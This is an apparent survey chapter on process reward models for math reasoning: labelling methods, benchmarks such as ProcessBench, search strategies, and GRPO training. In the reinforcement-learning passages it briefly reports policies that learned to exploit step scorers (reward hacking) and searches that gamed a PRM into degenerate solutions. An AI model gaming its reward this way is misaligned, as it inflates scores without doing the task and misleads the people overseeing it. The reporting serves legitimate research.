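Wang and colleagues tested the PRM on 256 solutions per problem from each of three open models, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. They also tried weighting the votes by these scores, as Uesato and colleagues had done. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The MATH results use the 500-problem test set from *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

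| Generator and test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Voting weighted by ORM | Voting weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B, GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B, MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
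| DeepSeek-67B, MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat the ORM in every row, by about a point on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. With weighted voting, the lead almost disappeared on GSM8K and shrank to between 1.1 and 3.2 points on MATH. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam of 33 questions, marked out of 100, the answers chosen by the PRM scored nine points higher than those chosen by the ORM.

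On MATH, the PRM was also better at selecting solutions than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues don't claim that this shows rollout labels are more accurate than human ones. Their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while those in the test came from much weaker open models.

Lightman and colleagues had left the generator fixed, but Wang and colleagues also trained theirs, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward from the PRM at the end of each step. For comparison they ran PPO with a single reward from an ORM at the end of the solution. The figures are for one answer per problem, with no selection.

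| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| PPO with the ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

For Mistral-7B, the ORM alone gave about 60% of the PRM's gain on both tests. On MATH, using the PRM to choose among the trained policy's solutions gave 41.1%, less than the 42.3% from majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. Combining the PRM with voting still helped, raising accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

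### Finding the first error by halving

Running a completer from every step takes a lot of compute. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2024) proposed OmegaPRM, a search that needs less. They follow Lightman and colleagues in labelling only up to the first mistake, so the search only has to find that mistake.

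In a 16-step solution whose first error is in step 11, the search first runs eight continuations from the end of step 8. Some reach the right answer, so it treats steps 1 to 8 as correct. None succeed from the end of step 12, so the error is in steps 9 to 12. Some succeed from the end of step 10 but none from the end of step 11, so the error is in step 11. The search uses 32 continuations, while labelling all 16 steps would use 128. For $M$ steps and $k$ continuations per check, the number of continuations grows as $k\log M$ instead of $kM$.

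The saving depends on the checks being right. If one of the continuations from step 12 reaches the answer by luck, the search moves on to steps 13 to 16 and never returns to step 11.

OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations it has paid for. It stores them in a tree whose branches are alternative ways of continuing the same partial solution, and starts later searches from stored continuations that ended in a wrong answer. It favours those that begin from a partial solution with a high success rate, because the model should have been able to avoid the mistake. The main part of the priority score is

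$$Q=\alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}}\,\beta^{\ell/L},$$

where $\mathrm{MC}$ is the soft label of the partial solution, $\ell$ is the continuation's length in tokens, and the researchers set $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.9$ and $L=500$. A 500-token failure scores 0.76 if it follows a partial solution with a success rate of 75%, and 0.54 if the rate was 25%. Lightman and colleagues had chosen convincing wrong solutions for their labellers on similar grounds.

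With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels by this method and 200,000 by labelling every step, which they describe as a 75-fold gain in efficiency. Repeatedly halving a 16-step solution reduces the work only about fourfold, so most of the gain must come from reusing the tree. But labels from the same tree share much of their text, so 75 times as many labels probably provide less than 75 times as much information.

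They trained a PRM on 1.5 million of the labels and report that the method raised a version of Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. Most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a majority vote, which reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data added nothing. With Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, majority voting reached 54.7%. Their PRM raised this to 58.2%, the PRM800K one to 57.2% and the Math-Shepherd one to 57.4%.

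### Chance of success and soundness

A person who labels a step judges whether the step is right. A rollout label estimates something else:

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_i)=P(\text{right final answer}\mid \text{problem},\,s_1,\dots,s_i,\,\text{completer}).$$

A step's label is based on its value, the reinforcement learning term for the expected success from a given position. The value depends on the completer as well as on the steps, so a stronger completer can change the label even if the step stays the same.

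A step's value doesn't always match its soundness. A false step can have a value above zero if a later mistake may cancel it, and a sound step can have a value near zero if the problem is hard. OpenAI's generator solved one trigonometry problem in only two of 1,860 attempts. A completer with that success rate, starting from a sound first step, would fail all eight of its attempts about 99 times in 100, and the step would get a hard label of 0. Luo and colleagues dropped problems that were too hard or too easy for their model to limit such errors.

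Rollout labels are therefore a more detailed form of outcome supervision. An ORM's training label at any point in a solution is the result of that solution's own ending, while a soft label averages the results of eight fresh endings. Both come from the answer key, and a model trained on either learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. Under Lambert's classification, a model trained on rollout labels is still a PRM, even though nobody has judged the individual steps.

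Lightman and colleagues argued that supervising steps helps with credit assignment and encourages reasoning that people can check. Rollout labels still help with credit assignment, since a fall in the success rate shows roughly where a solution went wrong. But they don't encourage checkable reasoning, because even an unreadable step gets a good label as long as the completer can reach the correct answer from it. Wang and colleagues openly define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The term "process supervision" therefore came to include a method without the human judgement on which the safety argument rested.

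### A test of finding the first wrong step

Best-of-N can't measure how much this difference matters, because it grades only the final answer of the chosen solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, provides a more direct test. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model being tested has to identify the first wrong step or mark the solution as free of errors.

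One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. The error is in the step that states cos θ = cos(180° − θ), where the right-hand side should have a minus sign.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on the location of its first error, and added up to two more annotators when the first three disagreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

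The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error ($a$) and the share of sound solutions that it passes ($b$):

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that passes everything gets $a=0$ and therefore scores zero, as does one that rejects everything.

Among the annotated solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024 and the sample was not random, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other systems, but the rate rose with difficulty for all the models. This is a problem for rollout labels, which count a continuation as a success whenever its answer is right, because many of those successes contain mistakes on the hardest problems.

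### Rollouts, a model judge and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also from the Qwen team, compared sources of labels. The team had tried to build a PRM from rollout labels and been disappointed. For the comparison, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Two had rollout labels, the third had labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that read each solution and judged its steps, and the fourth was PRM800K. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks.

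| Source of the labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for training models to find errors, even though they came from the smallest dataset. They also generalised well. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, but the model trained on it scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH, against 19.8 for the better of the two rollout-trained models. Rollout labels gave better results only on GSM8K.

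The comparison with human labels is imperfect because PRM800K contains different solutions from a different generator. The model judge and the Qwen rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the gap between those two rows comes from the labels. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on rollout labels passed only 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels passed 95.4%. This would be expected if a completer often fails to finish hard problems from good steps. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95.0% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones.

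On best-of-8 the order of the last three rows is reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how best-of-N is scored: a PRM gets credit for choosing a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, and so loses credit if it correctly marks such a solution down. Their evidence includes the 259 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that have a right answer and a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 1.2% of them and one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. The explanation is plausible, but the best-of-8 averages differ by only 1.6 points at most, and all four are below the 66.2% that majority voting reached without a reward model.

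Several published PRMs had drifted towards judging answers. Zhang and colleagues found that, for four of these PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the last one, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Rollout labels also change how step scores should be combined. On a hard problem, the steps of a correct solution might have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 as the completer's task gets easier. Their product is 0.027, which is much too low for a correct solution, while the last value is 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or model judgements.

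To fix this, they combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

Researchers still disagree about soft and hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference before filtering, much like Wang and colleagues, but found hard labels substantially better after filtering a larger dataset in the same way. They argue that a step is either right or wrong, so a label of 0.4 on a sound step only gives the model a misleading training signal. Luo and colleagues found soft labels better: their PRM classified steps with 70.1% accuracy when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. The studies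 used different models, data and tests, and none of them isolates the cause of the disagreement.

### Trained scorers against general models

ProcessBench also allowed a comparison with general language models that had no special training as graders. Zheng and colleagues asked these models to name the first wrong step in each solution. The table adds the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues later trained on filtered labels.

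| Model | Use | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Prompted | 19.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, rollout labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, filtered labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, filtered labels | 78.3 |
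| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs were worse at finding errors than the best prompted models. Their results support this, but the prompted models that beat the PRMs were mostly much larger. With model size held fixed, training helped a lot. The first and third rows start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and training on human step labels raised its score from 19.9 to 56.5. Training on filtered automatic labels instead raised the score to 73.5, though this took far more data and a judge ten times the model's size.

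The more lasting result is in the last row, where OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat every PRM in the table even though Zheng and colleagues did not train it for this task. A prompted model can write out its check of a step before giving a verdict, while these PRMs have to produce a score immediately.

### Equations without the words

*What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of a step such models respond to. One copy of a small Llama model described the next step in words and another carried out the calculation, so every step had a verbal part and a mathematical part. A tree search with rollouts estimated the value of each step. The researchers then trained reward models contrastively to prefer the better step in pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7.

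They varied the reward model's input and used the reward model to guide the Llama model by choosing the best of five candidates at each step. The accuracies below are for reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B.

| What the reward model sees | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| Words and equations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Equations only | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Only the latest equation | 82.1% | 37.5% |
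| Everything so far, plus the next step in words but not its equation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing all the words made no statistically significant difference. The model that saw all the equations did better than the one that saw only the latest, so it was checking more than the arithmetic of a single line. But a reward model that had to judge the next step from its description in words was almost useless here. With a different base model, it helped by 3.3 points on GSM8K but hardly at all on MATH.

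Ma and colleagues conclude that these models have difficulty assessing logic in ordinary language. The last row involves a harder task than the others, though, because that reward model had to judge a plan before seeing the calculation. The labels also came from rollouts, so the result may not hold for PRMs trained on human judgements. Even so, these reward models could score solutions without the words, which people rely on heavily to follow them.

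### Labels without an answer key

All the rollout methods need problems with known answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without the answers as well. Their method relies on the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a plus or minus sign placed after each step. For a solution with a possible first error at step $j$, the score is

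$$\mathcal{S}(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+},$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. If there is no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^{+}$ over all the steps. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. An error at step 2 then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, an error at step 1 has 0.10, an error at step 3 has 0.11, and no error has 0.16. The model's best guess is step 2.

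On its own, this is just a way to get a model's judgement. The method's main addition is to put several marked solutions into one prompt, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and to score the whole set together. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to choose error positions that get a high joint score. This score can be spuriously high when every solution has the same label, so the method needs a correction for this.

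They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both as the judge and as the starting point for the PRM, with the solutions from PRM800K but none of its labels. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judging each solution separately, scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 in the same order. The PRM's average, about 48, falls between those of the rollout-trained and human-trained models of Zhang and colleagues, though the PRM is twice their size. These labels are meant to show whether a step is sound rather than how likely it is to lead to a right answer, but their accuracy is limited by what the judging model can recognise.

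*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step annotations still matter for this task. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are machine-made substitutes for annotations, got a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's method beat a supervised PRM by 9.2% in a shared set-up, and beat Qwen's 7B-class filtered-label approach by 4.2% on the MATH portion. The Qwen PRM, which had much more step supervision, was still the strongest overall.

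The source of the labels made almost no difference to how well PRMs chose answers. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs on best-of-8 selection, and their averages ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, with the unsupervised one at 60.1%. They argue that a PRM doesn't need to locate errors perfectly to be useful. That is fair if the purpose is to get right answers, but not if it is to check the reasoning, which depends on locating the errors.

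The unsupervised PRM also served as a reward in training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 47% on three benchmarks after training on this PRM's scores, and 43% after training on a check of the final answer. When a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained with a PRM built from the human labels in PRM800K, it learned within 50 updates to raise its reward without solving problems better (reward hacking), and the run collapsed. The same policy did not do this with the unsupervised PRM, but a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually learned to exploit both PRMs.

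## Choosing among answers with a step scorer

A PRM can raise accuracy without any further training of the policy, by deciding which of the policy's outputs to keep. Best-of-N does this with finished solutions, but one wrong solution with an inflated score is enough to lose the problem. Reward-weighted voting reduces that risk. It adds up the scores $S_j$ of all the solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total:

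$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j:\,a_j=a}S_j .$$

Suppose a policy writes six solutions to the fraction problem discussed earlier, whose correct answer is 14. Three give the answer 2, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Two give 14, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The last gives the denominator, 35, by mistake and scores 0.9. Majority voting picks 2 and best-of-N picks 35. Weighted voting picks 14, with a total score of 1.5 against 0.9 for 35 and 0.7 for 2.

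Combining a step scorer with majority voting can work even when the scorer is mediocre. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), two PRMs failed to beat majority voting when they picked single solutions, but did beat it when their scores weighted the votes. Both methods require generating N full solutions and scoring each one. The compute for scoring isn't trivial, because the usual PRMs have about 7 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model that writes the solutions, according to *TrajSelector* (2025).

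### Scoring unfinished solutions

A PRM can also score an unfinished solution, so a search can abandon a bad start early. In beam search, the policy generates several versions of the next step, the PRM scores each partial solution, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring ones. In a common version, the policy generates $N$ first steps, the search keeps the top $N/M$, and the policy generates $M$ continuations of each, which brings the number back to $N$.

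The table below works through the fraction problem with $N=4$, $M=2$ and invented scores.

| Round | Partial solution | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | B: denominator d, numerator (d + 7)/3 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 1 | C: write the fraction as 2k/5k | 0.55 | No |
| 1 | D: numerator x, denominator 7 − 3x | 0.15 | No |
| 2 | A, then 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.92 | Yes |
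| 2 | A, then 5x = 6x + 14 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 2 | B, then 5(d + 7) = 6d | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | B, then 5d + 7 = 6d | 0.30 | No |
| 3 | A, 5x = 6x − 14, then x = 14 | 0.97 | Finished |
| 3 | A, 5x = 6x − 14, then x = 14 | 0.96 | Finished |
| 3 | A, 5x = 6x + 14, then x = 14 | 0.45 | Finished |
| 3 | A, 5x = 6x + 14, then x = −14 | 0.20 | Finished |

A weighted vote over the four finished solutions gives 14 a total of 2.38 against 0.20. The policy wrote 12 steps, as many as four independent three-step solutions would need. But the search discarded C, which is sound and leads to the answer fastest (5k = 6k − 7, so k = 7). In round 2 a line with a wrong sign narrowly outscored a correct line from B, and from then on every surviving solution started with A. If A had contained a subtle mistake, the search could not have returned to a different first step.

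Lookahead search is meant to make the scores more reliable. The policy generates up to $k$ steps beyond the current one, and the PRM's score at the end of those steps becomes the current step's score. This takes about $k+1$ times as much compute.

Monte Carlo tree search stores partial solutions in a tree, so it can return to branches it left earlier. In each cycle, it follows a path down the tree, balancing high-scoring branches against little-explored ones, and adds a new step. The policy then completes the solution from that step, the PRM scores the result, and the search uses that score to update the average for every branch on the path. Each cycle requires at least one completion, so token use grows quickly.

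### Easy and hard problems

The best-known study of these methods predates the open reasoning models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2-S* on the 500 MATH test problems from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspected a mismatch between PaLM's solutions and those in the dataset, which GPT-4 had written, so they used rollouts to label PaLM's own steps instead.

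"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" sorted problems into five groups by the model's success rate over 2,048 sampled solutions to each, then compared search methods at equal budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with weighted votes at small budgets, but its advantage shrank at large ones, where it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget.

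The averages combine opposite trends across difficulty groups. Beam search got worse on the two easiest groups as the budget grew, but it consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth, presumably because the policy rarely reached the right answer there unaided. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

Along with the decline on easy problems, some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the search exploiting the PRM. A search that optimises the score more strongly also finds more cases where the score is wrong, which would explain why lookahead search, the strongest optimiser of the three, did so badly.

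Choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. This comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty. To benefit, a developer would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

### More attempts or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also compared this kind of search with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. A larger model costs more to train and more for every token it writes. If it has $M$ times as many parameters and the same training data, then for the same total computation the smaller model can write

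$$M+3(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}$$

times as many tokens per problem, where $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the number of tokens in pretraining and $D_{\text{inference}}$ the number the larger model will write in use. With $M=14$, a lightly used model with a $D_{\text{inference}}$ of 0.16 times $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ leaves room for about 258 attempts per problem. At 0.79 times the figure is 63, and at 22 times it is only 16.

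The small model with search generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when the expected use was light, while the large model did better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. Search is therefore least worthwhile for a company with many users, which can spread the cost of training a larger model over far more answers.

A third set of experiments in the study came closer to what reasoning models later did. The researchers fine-tuned the model to revise its answers after seeing up to four earlier wrong attempts. Revising in sequence worked slightly better than making the same number of independent attempts. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones when it kept revising, so the researchers used a verifier or a vote to choose among the revisions.

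### When more candidates stop helping

Later work attributed the failure to the scorer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. With a single finished solution per problem on GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search led ordinary sampling by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH, even though it generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept.

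Coverage somewhat favours independent sampling because it doesn't account for having to pick out the right solution. But Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches that used a scorer trained on outcomes. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the policy had written a partial solution that could still reach the right answer, but the scorer ranked every such solution too low for the search to keep it.

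Search depends on scores from the middle of a solution, where they are least reliable. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen's own 7-billion-parameter PRM on 23 sets of problems. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Average accuracy was 72.7% for best-of-8, 71.9% for the better form of beam search, 71.4% for majority voting and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The tree searches generated considerably more tokens but did no better than best-of-8. At least one of the eight solutions sampled for best-of-8 was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM sometimes failed to rank a correct solution first.

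Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found a similar dependence on difficulty. Choosing answers by reward model score (best-of-N) did worse than majority voting on problems the policy usually solved, but better on hard ones. For most problems, the wrong answers that the reward models scored highest were rare, appearing fewer than five times among the samples. Drawing more samples or sampling more randomly produces more of these rare answers, and both changes hurt best-of-N.

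Their remedy builds on weighted voting, in which a rare answer lacks support from other solutions. They also stop sampling early when the policy's answers mostly agree, and start new samples from promising partial solutions. The table gives some of their results on MATH.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N with a PRM | 61% | 62% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
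| Combined remedy, with a PRM | 76% | 67% |

Beam search greatly improved one policy's results but did not improve the other's, so a result for one pair of policy and scorer is weak evidence of how well beam search will work with another pair.

### Models that check themselves

None of these policies was a reasoning model. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. They used two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems per year, and a Chinese olympiad set, CNMO24, whose scores are consistent with 18 problems. In one condition, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM ranked the solutions by their lowest step score. In another, each model graded its own solutions. The figures are percentages of problems solved, with 64 samples per problem except in the first row.

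| Method | QwQ, AIME24 | QwQ, AIME25 | QwQ, CNMO24 | R1, AIME24 | R1, AIME25 | R1, CNMO24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 73.3 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 77.8 |
| Majority voting | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Best-of-64, PRM | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Best-of-64, own scores | 90.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| At least one right | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 88.9 |

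The PRM and the vote tied in every column. Of the 18 further comparisons, with 8, 16 or 32 samples, 11 were ties, five favoured the vote and two favoured the PRM. In nearly all the comparisons that were not ties, the two methods differed by only one problem. Feng and colleagues say that PRMs often do worse than majority voting here, but the safer reading is that the PRM did not improve on voting, which needs no scorer.

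One likely reason is that the scorer was worse at finding errors than the models it scored. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, QwQ-32B reached an F1 of 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 83.5, against 78.3 for the PRM. Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for final answers alone, and it got better at finding wrong steps as its accuracy improved. A model that has learned to check its work can go back and fix a step before it answers, so it does much of what beam search does from outside within a single chain of thought.

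Step scorers are also poorly suited to long chains, which contain false starts, asides and second thoughts, with no markers showing where one step ends. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) split the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and a Google model at blank lines and scored the pieces with the same 72-billion-parameter PRM. The scores for the two models overlapped heavily, which the paper interprets as a sign that the PRM has limited ability to tell better reasoning from worse. The overlap could also mean that the two sets of reasoning were about equally good.

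Scoring a chain by its lowest step also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. If a step scores 0.05 and a later line corrects the error, the chain still scores 0.05, the same as if the error had been left in place. Feng and colleagues used this rule, so the PRM might have done better with a different way of combining the scores.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained a scorer to allow for corrections. Its training data included pairs of consecutive steps, and a pair counted as good if a sound step followed a bad one. They compared it with an ordinary PRM by using each to pick the next step from several candidates written by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the number of candidates increased from two to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with the ordinary PRM but rose from 72.2%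 to 80.0% with the new scorer. However, the Qwen model was not a reasoning model, and the percentages suggest a test of only about 90 problems.

A scorer trained on short solutions to familiar problems may also work less well on other problems. Cinquin and colleagues found that their PRM's scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of its training problems, than on other sets. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), best-of-N with a PRM consistently beat majority voting on GSM8K, but majority voting did best on average over six mostly harder benchmarks.

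Sampling in parallel can still be faster than generating a single long chain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that lengthening one chain used fewer tokens than majority voting for the same accuracy, but voting could be up to 1.6 times faster because the chains run side by side. This speed advantage supports drawing several samples, but not using a PRM to choose among them. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) uses voting because it works with any reasoning model and needs no extra trained scorer, which might rate a wrong solution highly.

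### Where a verifier still adds accuracy

The last row of the table shows that a better scorer could do much better on the reasoning models. On AIME25, at least one of QwQ's 64 attempts was right on 28 of the 30 problems, and voting chose the right answer on 23 of them. Across all six columns, letting the models grade their own solutions got four more problems right than voting did, but self-grading was unreliable on the hardest problems. On one CNMO24 problem, QwQ approved 55 of its 64 solutions, and only two of those were right. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 on the same problem, and ten of those were right.

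Trained step scorers also continue to improve. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that its scorer achieves a slightly higher best-of-N average over six generators than Qwen's PRM, even though Qwen's had additional large-scale step supervision. Other researchers now use verifiers that reason in writing before giving a score, as *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes.

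Outside mathematics, the evidence is more favourable to selection. On common-sense questions, Li and colleagues' method, running on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 72.0% with about 1,100 tokens per question, while a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size scored 64.8% with about 3,600. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM choosing among eight solutions beat majority voting on average across logic and language-inference tests, although a perfect selector would have done much better.

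*Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) also reports gains from search, using a model that answers questions about images and writes its reasoning in explicitly separated steps. Selecting answers with a PRM clearly beat voting, and choosing the best candidate at every step improved results further with the same amount of sampling. The format probably helped, since the PRM always had a complete step to score.

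## Step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

A PRM's mistakes do more damage when it scores rollouts in reinforcement learning than when it chooses among finished solutions. In best-of-N, a flaw in the PRM matters only if one of the samples triggers it. In training, the policy gets extra reward every time it triggers the flaw, so each update makes it do so more often.

### One reward at the end

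If the reward depends only on the final answer, training on a wrong 30-step solution makes every step less likely, even if 29 of them were sound. Credit assignment still works on average, because sound steps appear more often in solutions that succeed, but it takes many rollouts. For example, if a careless step lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, it takes roughly 200 rollouts with the step and 200 without it to distinguish the difference from noise. Step rewards are meant to reduce the number of rollouts needed.

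*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe as widely used for reasoning models. Its predecessor PPO compares each rollout with a baseline, the reward that a second model expects from that point on. The second model is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and compute. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

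$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, and $\hat A_{i,t}$ is the advantage of its token $t$, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that token's probability. Suppose the policy writes four solutions and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of the right solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and every token of the others gets about −0.58. If all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

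### Adding step scores to GRPO

DeepSeek also tried GRPO with a reward at the end of each step. A PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The algorithm pools these scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores $\tilde r$ for its own step and all later ones:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{k\,\ge\,\text{step of }t}\tilde r_{i,k}.$$

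The table illustrates this with two invented three-step solutions. Solution A is correct, and solution B goes wrong at its second step.

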